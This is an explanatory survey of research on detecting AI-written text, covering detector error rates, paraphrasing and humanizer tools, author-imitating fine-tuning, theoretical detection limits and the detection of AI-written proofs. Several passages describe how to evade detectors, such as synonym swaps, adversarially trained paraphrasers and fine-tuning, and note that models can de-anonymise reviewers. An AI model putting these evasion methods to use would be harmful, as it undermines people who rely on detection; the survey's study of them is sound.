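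Nobody independently established who wrote those articles, so either the models wrongly flagged journalists' own writing as AI more often than in the main test, or Pangram missed some AI articles. The false positive rate is therefore much less certain for current writing than for old datasets.

### How far to trust the written explanations

*The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* argues that AI detectors, unlike plagiarism software, can't produce evidence that anyone can check. A frontier model's explanation partly answers this objection because it quotes particular passages. Different models mostly quoted the same evidence and interpreted it the same way, although they agreed less about which piece was decisive. The cues they cited also matched earlier research, which had identified hedged assertions, for example, as a sign of AI prose.

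An explanation can be plausible without being the real cause of the verdict. Of Claude Opus 5.5's explanations for fully human texts, 9.5% used a date in the text as evidence that the text was older than language models. On human texts that an AI had edited, the model's accuracy was 35% when it used this argument and 80% overall. Yet when the researchers changed every year in 190 dated documents to 2026, at most four verdicts on prose changed, no more than when they ran the same prompt twice. The date seems to have been a justification for a verdict the model would have reached anyway.

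Other reasons are easy to fake. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly judged that a person had written one story's prose, citing grammatical slips such as "mistook greatness with size". Anyone can add such slips, and they can't help identify a careful human writer who makes none.

### What an overseer gains and loses

Software improves most on human readers when there are many texts to check and few are AI-written. An ordinary reader's flags are then nearly worthless, and five expert readers cost about $14 per text. Software with a false positive rate near 0.1% can search thousands of posts for a few AI-written ones and give a moderator a short list of mostly correct flags.

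Each detector has its own definition of AI-written text built in, so the overseer loses some control over what counts as an offence. A school may want to allow a non-native speaker's draft that a model has rephrased, a case Jabarian and Imas raise, but its detector may flag the draft. The overseer also depends on a vendor to keep up with new models. Good results on plainly prompted text are a poor guide to results on text that imitates a particular author, which detectors missed far more often in a July 2026 test by Epoch AI. None of Desai's 24 datasets consists of mathematical proofs.

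Using these models to check for AI writing also puts confidentiality at risk, because they can identify individual human writers. Claude Fable 5.2 identified the reviewer in 55% of 15,136 anonymous ICML reviews from 2020 whose authorship had never been public. An organiser who pastes an anonymous review into a chatbot to check for AI writing could learn who wrote it by asking one more question.

An institution can reduce some of these risks by testing a detector on its own archive before using it on anyone. Essays from before 2022 are almost certainly human, so every flag on them is a false positive. The archive has to be large. Even if the detector flags nothing, it takes about 3,700 essays to bring the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the false positive rate down to 0.1%. The test may still understate the rate for today's students, because people who use language models may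 start to write like them. *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) describes this influence as blurring the line between human and AI writing.

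## AI text that has been paraphrased or given another writer's style

Most detectors look for traces of a model's default style, so changing the style should make AI text harder to catch. For *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (2023), Krishna, Song and colleagues built a language model that rewords passages, ran AI text through it and found that detection fell sharply. They called the detectors of the time "not useful in their current state given how easy they are to evade".

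Results from 2026 tests are less clear-cut. The effect of rewording depends heavily on how thorough it is and on whether a person or a model wrote the original.

### Searching a store of past outputs

Krishna and colleagues also proposed a defence called *retrieval*, which doesn't rely on style. The company that runs a model stores everything the model writes. To check a suspicious text, the company searches the store for an output with a similar meaning and treats a close match as evidence that its model wrote the text. Paraphrasing keeps the meaning, so a paraphrased output should still match.

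The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) points out that only a model's owner can check a text against the model's stored outputs. A university would need the cooperation of every AI company its students might use, and a student who runs an open model on a laptop leaves no record with any of them. Storing every output also raises privacy concerns. The survey reports that five rounds of paraphrasing can reduce the accuracy of this method, called retrieval, by 75%, although it's unclear whether the text kept its original meaning.

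Retrieval can't establish who had the ideas, either. If a student asks a chatbot to polish an essay, the polished version goes into the store, and a later search will find it. The match is good evidence that the model produced the final wording, but the argument may be entirely the student's.

### Light and heavy paraphrasing

In *Detecting the Machine*, Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) had a small language model rewrite 200 AI answers from each of two question-and-answer collections, first lightly and then heavily. Five trained classifiers scored the originals, the rewrites and 200 human answers from each collection.

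Light rewriting raised the AUROC in nine of the ten combinations of classifier and collection. According to the paper, it did so in all ten, but the paper's own results show one classifier's AUROC falling from 0.990 to 0.951. Heavy rewriting, which was meant to remove typical signs of AI writing, lowered the AUROC in eight of the ten. In one collection, the classifier with the largest drop caught 99.5% of the original answers and 67.5% of the heavy rewrites.

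Light rewriting probably makes AI text easier to detect because the rewriting model adds its own stylistic patterns to those already in the text. The expert readers in Russell's study noticed something similar in GPT-4o's paraphrases.

However, AUROC is a poor guide to whether paraphrased text escapes a strict detector. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) tested nine detectors on text reworded by the 2023 paraphraser. They set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of ordinary human texts. The table shows four of the nine, including Fast-DetectGPT (a quicker version of DetectGPT) and RADAR (a classifier trained to resist paraphrasing).

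| Detector | AUROC before and after paraphrasing | AI texts caught before and after | Paraphrased human texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.854, 0.935 | 74%, 68% | 14% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.828, 0.913 | 69%, 59% | 20% |
| RADAR | 0.874, 0.857 | 24%, 21% | 3% |
| Predictability alone | 0.752, 0.693 | 21%, 6% | 0% |

AUROC rose for five of the nine detectors, yet all nine caught fewer AI texts. Both can happen if paraphrasing makes the scores of AI texts more alike. Suppose 70% of AI texts score above every human text and 30% score below every human text. The AUROC is 0.70, and a threshold that flags 1% of human texts catches 70% of the AI texts. Now suppose that after paraphrasing, 60% of AI texts score above every human text and 40% score above all but the top 1% of human texts. The AUROC rises to 0.996, but the same threshold catches only 60% of the AI texts. An overseer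 who can tolerate few false accusations is worse off despite the higher AUROC.

Shill and Nandi conclude that a single pass of ordinary paraphrasing no longer hides AI text from most detectors. That is fair for Binoculars, which lost six percentage points, but less so for the weaker detectors. Shill and Nandi also acknowledge that tools built to evade detection still work. In one experiment they cite, researchers trained a paraphraser against several detectors at once, and the average detection rate fell to 0.1% at a false positive rate of 1%. But the panel of five expert readers still recognised every article that o1-pro had been used to disguise.

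Replacing words with synonyms lowered Binoculars' detection rate from 74% to 30%, a much larger drop than paraphrasing caused. A synonym is usually less probable than the word the model chose, so it raises the text's perplexity. The detection rate of RADAR, which doesn't calculate word probabilities, fell only from 24% to 16%.

To counter disguised AI text, Shill and Nandi paraphrased every text before scoring it with Fast-DetectGPT, so that all texts went through the same process. On a small sample, this lowered the detector's AUROC on undisguised text from 0.95 to 0.81, because the paraphraser removed much of the difference between human and AI writing that the detector relies on.

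The model that wrote a text can affect detection more than any later rewording. The detector Binoculars separated ChatGPT's text from human text perfectly (AUROC 1.000) but scored only 0.430 on text from an older open model. These texts date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures may not hold for current models.

### Human text that AI has reworded

The last column of the table above covers paraphrased texts that a person originally wrote. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 20% of them at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of untouched human texts. Shill and Nandi treat these flags as false accusations.

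Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, treat the same kind of flag as a correct detection. They collected 1,800 human texts from news stories, creative writing and web pages. For each one, four small open models each wrote a new text on the same topic, reworded their own text, and separately reworded the human original. The table shows the share of these texts that three detectors flagged, again with thresholds that flagged 1% of the human originals.

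| Detector | Text written by AI | AI text reworded by the same model | Human text reworded by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 91% | 78% | 31% |
| Binoculars | 94% | 83% | 15% |
| RADAR | 67% | 65% | 12% |

Human text reworded by AI is neither fully human-written nor fully AI-written. The detector Binoculars flags 15% of it, 15 times the rate for untouched human writing. The unflagged 85% are errors if authors must write their own sentences, while the flagged 15% are errors if the rules allow language help.

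The experiment can't show that detectors pick up traces of a human author in reworded text, because the models changed the human texts much more than they changed their own. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different), the average change was 0.60 for human originals and 0.35 for AI ones. Perrone and Romano acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the original author from the effect of heavier editing.

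A model changes less when it rewords its own text, because much of that text is already close to how it would write. Other researchers have used this difference to build detectors that have a model rewrite a suspicious text and measure how much the text changes.

The low detection rates in the last column also partly reflect the choice of detectors. In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) trained a classifier on human posts from X (formerly Twitter) and AI paraphrases of them. The classifier was right 90% of the time when GPT-4o had paraphrased the post once, and 94% of the time after three rounds. The frontier models in Desai's study also recognised most AI-edited human texts. AI rewording evidently leaves detectable signs, but older detectors that look for text written entirely by AI are poor at finding them.

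### What humanizers do to the facts

Sellers of humanizers promise text that passes as human. Public rankings of these tools measure how well they evade detectors and preserve the original's overall meaning, but a tool can do well on both and still change a date or a name. In *Humanized but Still True?*, Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026) checked whether such details stayed the same in 363 rewrites by 11 commercial humanizers, all from the October 2026 round of one such ranking.

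A program extracted numbers, dates, names and passages in quotation marks from each source text, then looked for them in the rewrite. Twenty of the 33 source texts contained at least one such detail. Each humanizer changed or dropped at least one detail in 35% to 65% of those 20 texts.

Many of the changes were to quotations, which makes the result look worse than it is. Nine of the 15 quoted passages were things like sample phrases for a job application, which a writer can reword without making anything false. When only changes to numbers, dates and names are counted, the tools damaged between 11% and 58% of texts, and ten of the 11 tools damaged more than 20%. With about 20 texts per tool, these figures are too imprecise to rank the tools, but they are high enough to show that the problem is common.

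The checking program flags some harmless rewording and misses some changes in meaning. It counted replacing "two decades" with "twenty years" as a change. It also passed a rewrite that turned advice to rest for two or three days before an event into advice to take it easy the day before, because the number 2 appeared elsewhere in the text. Only AI systems checked the program's accuracy, so a human audit would be useful.

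An open humanizer did much better with numbers and names, keeping at least 97% of them in text from US federal agencies. But it reworded 67% to 78% of the quotations, most of them statements by named people, despite instructions to leave quotations unchanged.

Tools that evaded detectors better did not reliably alter more details. The correlation between preserving details and evading detection was −0.46 (95% confidence interval −0.65 to 0.08). The two tools worst at evading detection altered details in 45% and 55% of texts, so a customer could get text that was both inaccurate and easy to detect.

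An editor can act on a misquotation or a wrong date more easily than on a detector score, because the editor can check it against the source and it is an error whether a person or an AI made it. It is weak evidence of AI use, though, because people make these mistakes too.

Wang and colleagues also tested how humanizing affected detection, using 92 passages of federal prose. A model first reworded each passage in an exaggerated AI style, and the open humanizer then disguised the result. Humanizing made the text easier for Binoculars to detect, raising its AUROC from 0.54 to 0.65. It made the text harder to detect for Jev, a model that chooses between given answers and estimates their probabilities, lowering its AUROC from 0.94 to 0.86. At its default threshold, Jev also labeled 24% of the human originals as AI.

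### Imitating one writer, with and without further training

Instead of paraphrasing a finished text, a user can ask a model to write like a particular person from the start. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) gave six recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, samples of product reviews by 100 people and asked for new reviews in the same style. Most models usually failed, according to software that measures how similar two texts are in style. Gemini 3 Pro did best, but largely by copying phrases and whole sentences from the samples, which a simple check for copied text could catch. For most models, the imitations were more similar to each other than to the writing of the people they were meant to imitate.

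Fine-tuning is far more effective. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, compared AI and human imitations of 50 celebrated authors, including Margaret Atwood and Han Kang. They paid 28 writers, nearly all from leading American creative writing programmes, $75 for each excerpt of up to 450 words. The writers, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro all received the same material: 20 samples of the author's work, a description of the author's style and an outline of the excerpt.

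The researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors, using the author's complete works except the passage that the excerpt was meant to recreate. The median cost was $81 per author.

Readers then compared a human excerpt with an AI one, without knowing where either came from, and chose the better written one. In a separate task, they also saw the author's original passage and chose the excerpt closer to the author's style. The 28 writers served as expert readers but never judged their own work. Another 516 readers had college degrees but no special training in writing. The table shows how often each group chose the AI excerpt. The figures for ordinary prompting are calculated from the published odds ratios.

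| Readers and question | Prompted AI | Fine-tuned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| Experts, better written | 27% | 58% |
| General readers, closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers, better written | 57% | 70% |

The published odds ratios look more dramatic than the percentages behind them. For general readers judging the style of fine-tuned AI, the ratio is 16.65. This is the odds of choosing the AI excerpt divided by the odds of choosing the human one, which equals the square of the ordinary odds when there are only two excerpts. A reader who picks the AI excerpt 80% of the time has odds of 4 to 1, so the ratio is 16.

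The reversal among experts is still striking. It is clearest for style, where the fine-tuned models had a large advantage because they had trained on everything the author had published, while the human writers worked from 20 samples. The experts' preference for AI on quality was modest, with a 95% confidence interval from about 52% to 63%. The two columns also aren't fully comparable, because the prompted excerpts covered 50 authors and three models, while the fine-tuned ones covered 30 authors and one model.

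Detection software did even worse than the human writers on the fine-tuned excerpts. Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts and 3% of the fine-tuned ones, and GPTZero's rate fell from 91% to zero. Pangram flagged none of the human excerpts. Each fine-tuned model contributed one excerpt, so the 3% is apparently one excerpt in 30, and the 95% confidence interval extends only to about 17%.

Fine-tuning probably works because it replaces the default style the model got from its developers' adjustments. The more strongly Pangram scored a prompted excerpt as AI, the less likely experts were to choose it. Clichés accounted for about 16% of that link, leaving most of it unexplained. After fine-tuning, clichés no longer explained any measurable part of it. Wang and colleagues also mention a 2026 finding that supports this explanation. It showed that commercial detectors tend to mistake the output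 of base models, which have not yet been through those adjustments, for human writing.

### Preference is not recognition

Readers in this experiment often preferred the fine-tuned AI's writing, and two detectors missed it. But nobody had to say which excerpt an AI wrote, so the results don't show whether readers could have recognised the AI's writing. People can prefer a text and still identify its source, as participants usually did with GPT-4's explanations in the moral test.

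In interviews for *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) told 21 of the writers that they had chosen AI excerpts over human ones and asked how they felt about it. Many said they could no longer confidently tell high-quality AI writing from human writing. However, confidence has been a poor guide to accuracy in other experiments, and writers who had just learned that they had chosen the AI excerpts might underrate their ability to spot AI writing when looking for it.

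Dawkins and colleagues did ask about authorship, though for much shorter texts. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on ordinary posts from X and had it write new posts on divisive topics such as abortion and Brexit. They asked 250 people on a paid-task website whether a human or an AI had written each post they saw. Participants were right 61.2% of the time when the AI posts came from ordinary GPT-4o, and 53.9% when they came from the fine-tuned version.

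The participants were not selected for skill, and a post on X contains far less evidence than a 450-word excerpt. No published study has yet tested whether readers like Russell's experts can recognise text from a model fine-tuned on one author. They might do well, since some of them relied on content and originality as well as vocabulary. But much of what they looked for was the default style of AI models, which fine-tuning removes.

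A classifier trained on posts from the same fine-tuned model identified these posts more accurately than people did. It was right 71.6% of the time, down from 99.9% for ordinary GPT-4o. The accuracy of GPTZero, which had no such training, fell from 94.5% to 49.4%, no better than guessing.

### A limit on every detector

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues argued in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) that better software could not solve this problem indefinitely. They proved a limit on the AUROC of any detector, which the survey *Decoding the AI Pen* (2024) gives as

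$$\text{AUROC} \le \frac{1}{2} + TV - \frac{TV^2}{2}$$

TV is the total variation distance between human and AI writing, the same quantity that sets the lowest achievable error rate in Schnell's formula. By definition, the share of AI texts in any group of possible texts can exceed the share of human texts in it by at most TV. The texts that a detector flags are one such group. Its detection rate *D* therefore can't be higher than its false positive rate *F* plus TV, and it can't be higher than 1. AUROC is the area under the curve of *D* against *F*, so the largest possible area is

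$$\int_0^1 \min(F + TV,\, 1)\, dF = \frac{1}{2} + TV - \frac{TV^2}{2}$$

If TV is 0.2, the limit is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. At a false positive rate of 1%, no detector could catch more than 21% of AI texts. The flags from a detector that caught 21% could still be useful. If one text in ten were AI-written, about 70% of its flags would be correct.

The theorem doesn't specify the size of TV. Sadasivan and colleagues estimated it for several models and found that it shrank as models became more advanced. They therefore expected detection to get harder, except for watermarked text, which differs from human writing by design.

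That expectation has not come true so far for text in a model's default style. Since *D* can't exceed *F* plus TV, TV must be at least *D* minus *F*, and the results of the best detectors in Desai's study imply that TV was about 0.97 or higher for the texts they judged. By the same reasoning, Dawkins's figure of 71.6% accuracy on equal numbers of human and fine-tuned AI posts implies a TV of at least 0.43. The AI posts therefore differed considerably from human posts, although the people who judged them could barely tell the two apart.

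### More text from the same source

Chakraborty and colleagues (not Chakrabarty's team) replied to Sadasivan's argument in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023). They accepted the limit for a single text but pointed out that an overseer may have several texts from the same source. As long as human and AI writing differ at all, the total variation (TV) between collections approaches 1 exponentially fast as the collections grow.

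Suppose, for example, that the only difference between human and AI texts is a habit that appears in 60% of AI texts and 40% of human ones, so the total variation distance (TV) between them is 0.2. A reviewer with an odd number of independent texts from the same source does best to answer "AI" if more than half of them show the habit.

| Texts from one source | Best possible accuracy | TV | Limit on AUROC |
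|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 68% | 0.37 | 0.80 |
| 25 | 85% | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| 101 | 98% | 0.96 | 0.999 |

A forum moderator who can read a member's last hundred posts is in a much better position to detect AI text than a conference organiser with one review. But the texts have to come from one source. If a member writes half of their posts and generates the rest, pooling the posts weakens the evidence. The texts must also be reasonably independent, and a hundred sentences from one essay are not, because they share a topic and a style.

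The theorem also assumes that the detector has access to the probabilities that people and the model would produce each text. Overseers rarely have this information for a private fine-tuned model. A classifier that Dawkins and colleagues trained on ordinary GPT-4o posts was right only 50.5% of the time on posts from the fine-tuned version, and collecting more posts does little to help when accuracy is this close to chance.

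Training the classifier on posts from a different fine-tuned copy of GPT-4o raised its accuracy to 69.4%. Dawkins and colleagues still consider such substitutes inadequate, which is reasonable for judging single posts. But 69.4% could be enough for a moderator who suspects that one operator runs many accounts. If the classifier were equally accurate on human and AI posts and its errors were independent, a majority vote over 25 posts would be right about 98% of the time. However, the substitute copy was trained on the same collection of posts as its target, and a real moderator wouldn't have that collection.

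## Mathematical proofs by AI and by people

Writers have much less freedom in a mathematical proof than in an essay, because every step has to follow from earlier ones. Two correct proofs of the same theorem often share most of their content. Proofs are therefore a good place to look for signs of AI beyond wording, such as which earlier results the writer relies on.

### Proving Euclid's propositions again

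Euclid's *Elements*, the ancient Greek textbook of geometry and number theory, derives 465 propositions from definitions, postulates and "common notions" (general truths about equality and size). In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had three language models prove all 465 again. For each proposition, the model received the statement and a list of everything it could cite, including the earlier propositions. It had to write a proof and list every item it used. Claude Opus 4.6 did the full set three times, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did it once each.

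The researchers compared these lists with the references in Thomas Heath's English translation, the only human version in the study. They measured overlap with *Jaccard similarity*, which is the number of items that two lists share divided by the number of different items in both lists together:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Suppose a human proof cites propositions 4, 5 and 16. One AI proof cites propositions 4 and 5, definition 10, postulate 1 and common notion 1. A second cites the same items, but with common notion 3 instead of common notion 1. The two AI proofs share four of the six items they cite between them, so their similarity is 0.67. Each AI proof shares two of six items with the human proof, a similarity of 0.33.

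The real average similarities were close to these invented ones, at about 0.68 between two runs of Opus and about 0.37 between a run of Opus and Heath.

The 0.68 figure measures how closely one model agrees with itself, so it is weak evidence that AI models in general share a style. Li and colleagues report that different models also resembled one another more than they resembled Heath, which is better evidence. But with only one human text, there is no matching figure for how closely people's proofs resemble one another. Two mathematicians who independently reproved the *Elements* might overlap by no more than 0.37.

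Opus's proofs also have more citations, about 7.7 each compared with about 4.1 in Heath's. Even if Opus cited everything Heath did, the similarity would be only about 0.53, so a good part of the gap comes from how much Opus cites rather than which theorems it uses.

| | Heath | Opus 4.6 | Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations per proposition | 4.1 | 7.7 | about 10.5 | about 10.5 |
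| Share citing definitions, postulates or common notions | 13% | 40% | 40% | 48% |
| Proofs that take a different route from Heath's | – | 27% | 7% | 35% |
| Average length in words | 314 | 568 | 702 | 375 |

The second row shows the study's most striking result. Opus cites about 3.1 basic elements per proposition, compared with Heath's 0.5, and slightly more theorems (4.6 compared with 3.5). It mostly adds basic elements to a proof rather than replacing theorems with them. This only partly fits Li and colleagues' description of the AI style as "building from the ground up", meaning that models construct arguments from basic elements instead of citing later, more established results.

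The models may have cited more items partly because they had to list everything they used, while Heath left many postulates and common notions for the reader to supply. A person asked to justify every step would probably cite more definitions too. Telling GPT-6 Astra to prefer established propositions had almost no effect, but a model can follow that instruction and still list all the definitions it relies on.

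Citation distance better supports the researchers' description. Even when they counted only citations from one proposition to another, the AI proofs cited propositions from further back in the book than Heath's did.

### Different routes to the same theorem

To find out whether the arguments themselves differed, the researchers had an AI judge compare each proof with Heath's. About 68% of Opus's proofs used the same argument at a different level of detail, and about 5% had exactly the same citations. The other 27% used a different argument. For example, Heath's proof of proposition 5.18 is by contradiction and relies on three earlier theorems, while the AI proof works directly from the definition of proportion, and the two have no citations in common.

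Different routes were much more common for harder propositions. They made up 10% of Opus's proofs where Heath's proof was shortest and 69% where it was longest, probably because a long proof leaves more room for alternatives. Even when Opus took a different route, an average of 47% of the results it cited and Heath did not were ones that Heath's proof depends on indirectly.

Two of the researchers checked a random sample of 18 different-route proofs and agreed with the AI judge on all of them, though they considered four borderline. The check was small, and both researchers knew the aims of the study.

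The differences between models are evidence against a single AI way of reasoning. Fable took a different route from Heath in 7% of its proofs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 35%. The *Elements* was almost certainly in the models' training data, so Fable may have memorized more of it. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) also suggests that proof style depends partly on the individual model. Prompts could change every feature of style that the paper measured, but each model largely kept its own default profile.

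These results are averages over hundreds of proofs, and nobody tested whether an overseer could identify the author of a single proof from its citations. Doing so would be harder outside Euclid, because a research paper has no numbered list of everything its author may cite.

### Detecting AI proofs in research papers

In *SnapJudge*, Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026) tested whether software could identify individual proofs as AI-written. They collected proofs and ordinary paragraphs from papers posted between 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT's release, on arXiv, a site for research preprints. For each passage, they gave a language model the rest of the paper and asked it to write the missing part in the paper's style. This produced about 47,000 pairs of proofs and 45,000 pairs of paragraphs, with the AI versions written by 15 models.

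The researchers kept each passage in three forms: the LaTeX source (the code in which mathematicians type their papers), the text that software extracts from the PDF, and an image of the page. The form matters because extracting text from a PDF often scrambles formulas. They trained a separate detector on each form and named the one that reads images SnapJudge.

The table shows the share of passages by five leading commercial models that each detector flagged as AI-written. The researchers set the threshold to flag 0.1% of human passages, except in the rows for Pangram's own labels.

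| Detector | Form of the passage | Proofs caught | Paragraphs caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram 4, own labels | Extracted text | 32% | 69% |
| Pangram 4, own labels | LaTeX | 36% | 80% |
| Pangram 4, new threshold | Extracted text | 66% | 87% |
| Pangram 4, new threshold | LaTeX | 88% | 91% |
| Specialised detector | Extracted text | 88% | 92% |
| SnapJudge | Image | 92% | 93% |
| Specialised detector | LaTeX | 94% | 96% |

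Pangram's result on proofs is far below the 97% that a slightly later version achieved on the essays, stories and reviews in Desai's study. Most of the shortfall on LaTeX comes from Pangram's choice of threshold. Its scores separate human and AI proofs fairly well, and a lower threshold raises the share of AI proofs caught from 36% to 88%. The 88% figure is less certain than the other estimates because Huang and colleagues set the new threshold using only 3,000 human passages, so a 0.1% false-positive rate corresponds to just three flagged passages. They used about 350,000 passages for their own detectors.

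With Pangram's own labels, a flag is much stronger evidence that a proof is AI-written than the absence of a flag is that a person wrote it. If 100 of 1,000 proofs were AI-written, Pangram would flag about 32 of them and, on average, fewer than one of the 900 human proofs. About 68 of the 968 unflagged proofs, or 7%, would still be AI-written, compared with 10% before the check.

Older detectors that measure how predictable text is did not work on these proofs. Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT each flagged about 0.1% of the AI proofs in extracted text, no more than the share of human proofs they would flag.

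The specialised detectors may miss more proofs from new models. When the researchers trained smaller versions of the detectors without proofs from one of the commercial models and then tested them on that model's proofs, the average share caught fell from 88% to 81% for SnapJudge. It fell by 11 percentage points for the LaTeX detector, perhaps because that detector relied on coding habits that differ between models and aren't visible on the printed page.

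### What gives an AI proof away

Detectors may catch AI proofs because they contain more mistakes than human proofs. To test this, Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol judge whether each proof in 1,100 human-AI pairs was correct. The detectors still caught most of the AI proofs judged correct, at a rate only a few percentage points lower than for those judged incorrect. They flagged none of the human proofs judged incorrect, but with a false positive rate of 0.1%, they were unlikely to flag any.

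The detectors also caught most of the AI proofs that closely matched the human originals. Since the matching proofs make much the same argument, this is the best evidence that the detectors respond to how a proof is written. So a mathematician who rewrote an AI's argument by hand might well escape detection.

The experiment's design favours this conclusion, however. Each model had the theorem, the notation and the rest of the paper, which often limit how the missing proof can go. If the models had chosen their own approach, as they did with Euclid, the argument itself might have contained more clues to its authorship.

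It is less clear how much of the evidence is in the formulas. When the researchers removed the mathematics from the passages, the LaTeX detector caught far fewer of them. But they had trained it on passages with formulas, so it may have done badly partly because the altered passages differed from its training data. Simple word-counting classifiers lost only about two percentage points on proofs when the researchers retrained them without mathematical symbols, and they failed almost completely on the symbols alone. But these classifiers were already poor at the task, so they may have missed patterns in the formulas that a better detector could use.

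### How many proofs on arXiv are AI-written

Huang and colleagues also applied the LaTeX detector to a sample of arXiv papers from each month since 2018, taking one proof and one paragraph from each paper. In mathematics papers from August 2026, it flagged 17.6% of proofs and 23.1% of paragraphs. Both shares were close to zero before 2023.

False positives can't explain much of this, because at the same threshold the detector flagged only 0.008% of proofs from 2018, 2019 and 2021. It probably missed some AI-written proofs. It caught about 85% of the commercial models' proofs in the main test at that threshold, so if it caught AI-written proofs on arXiv at the same rate, the true share would be about 21%.

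Some of the flagged passages may be human writing that an AI polished. Even at a stricter threshold, the researchers' detectors flagged 17% to 42% of a collection of peer reviews that people wrote and AI then polished. The researchers later trained new detectors with a separate category for polished text. In any month, these classified at most 1.1% of recent arXiv passages as polished, compared with up to 31.1% as AI-generated. This suggests that polishing accounts for little of the total, though real authors may edit with AI in ways that the training examples didn't cover. In either case, the detectors classify the wording, so a flagged proof may still present an argument that a mathematician found.

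### Repetition in formal proofs

Formal proofs are written in a programming language such as Lean, so they contain little ordinary prose, and a small trusted program checks every step. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) compared about 26,000 Lean proofs from OpenAI's library of AI-written mathematics with 143,000 from mathlib, a library that hundreds of people have written and reviewed.

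His main measure is how well a proof avoids repeating itself. If an argument needs the same fact three times, its author can prove the fact once as an intermediate claim and then refer to it. The software first expands a proof by replacing every reference to an intermediate claim with the claim's full proof, and calls the resulting size *S*. It then finds *A*, the size when the proof keeps only those of the author's claims that save space, and *G*, the size when the software itself names every repeated piece worth naming. The share of the available compression that a collection achieves is

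$$\frac{\sum \log_2(S/A)}{\sum \log_2(S/G)}$$

where each sum runs over all the proofs. Suppose that a proof has 128 steps when fully expanded, 64 with the author's useful claims and 32 with the software's. The author has halved its length once, and the software has halved it twice, so the share is 1/2, or 50%.

| | mathlib | Human research projects | OpenAI's library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of compression achieved | 73% | 61% | 31% |
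| Same, for proofs without automation | 86% | 82% | 55% |
| Proofs that their intermediate claims make longer | 13% | 26% | 40% |

The first row exaggerates the difference. Lean has automated tools that fill in routine steps, often with very repetitive code, and OpenAI's proofs use them more. On average, OpenAI's proofs save slightly more through their claims than mathlib's do (0.035 bits compared with 0.029, where one bit means halving the length), but they could save about three times as much. The second row is a fairer comparison and still shows a clear gap.

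Mathlib is also unusually polished for human work, because reviewers shorten and tidy its proofs. The human research projects are a better match for OpenAI's, because both were written to reach particular results. However, there are only 11 human projects, from two research efforts.

Unnecessary claims are a better clue than missed compression to whether OpenAI or people wrote a project. If we compare a random OpenAI project with a random human research project, counting only proofs without automation, the OpenAI project achieves the smaller share of compression about 72% of the time. It scores higher 85% of the time on a measure of how much length badly chosen claims add. Almost all of this excess length comes from claims that the proof uses exactly once. Such claims save no space, but they can help a reader follow the argument, so they aren't necessarily bad writing. About three-quarters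 of the intermediate claims in mathlib are also used only once.

Formal proofs still contain wording, because authors name their results and assumptions. A simple language model trained on mathlib predicted OpenAI's code much less well than mathlib's own, and names accounted for 76% of the gap. Most of the gap seems to reflect mathlib's conventions, because the model predicted the human research code nearly as poorly as OpenAI's.

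This study and the Euclid one do not establish that AI makes poor use of earlier results in general, and Aryal found some evidence against that claim. When he treated each project's own lemmas as the intermediate claims, OpenAI's library and mathlib did not differ significantly. His measure also counts only exact repetition, so it misses the more typical lemma that a mathematician states in general terms and applies to several cases.

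### No blind test of mathematicians

No published experiment appears to have tested whether mathematicians can tell language models' proofs from human ones. Mathematicians have judged proofs without knowing their source, but for other purposes. For *PriorProof* (2026), four topologists compared 76 pairs of formal proofs and said which proof in each pair took the less standard route. For *RMA* (2026), at least three mathematicians assessed anonymised solutions to each research problem, but only for correctness.

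The closest test dates from 2013 and used a program that followed fixed rules, not a language model. Visitors to a mathematician's blog read three proofs of each of five simple theorems, one by the program, one by an undergraduate and one by a PhD student. While they thought they were just commenting on clarity and style, nobody suspected that a computer was involved. In a second round, readers knew that one proof in each set came from a program, and about half the voters picked it out, compared with the third expected from guessing. The program ended every proof with "we are done", which helped them. Many of the voters may not have been mathematicians.

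The studies of Euclid and Lean suggest what a skilled reader could look for, such as citations of obvious definitions or claims that a proof uses only once. But a difference that software finds across thousands of proofs may be too small for a person to notice in one. The experts who were good at spotting AI articles relied heavily on vocabulary and sentence structure, which vary less in proofs.

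### People thinking aloud and models' reasoning traces

A finished proof leaves out the false starts and doubts that came before it. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025) compares the reasoning of people and models as they work through problems. The researchers recorded people thinking aloud while solving 30 problems that needed no special knowledge, such as working out why a close friend takes a day or two to answer texts. They collected 1,346 human transcripts and 450 reasoning traces from 15 openly available models. GPT-4.1 then scored each transcript and trace from 0 to 2 on 28 features, including setting goals and checking steps.

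Every feature that appeared in the human transcripts also appeared in the models' traces, so the presence of any one of the 28 features does not show that reasoning is human. After adjusting for length, 25 of them were more common in the models' traces. People more often considered the circumstances and their own abilities, while models more often reasoned in an explicit sequence of steps.

Some of these differences may come from comparing speech with writing, since people who think aloud tend to leave out familiar steps. The differences may also depend on how long a model reasons. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) found that extended reasoning brought models' behaviour closer to the strategies people use to draw inferences.

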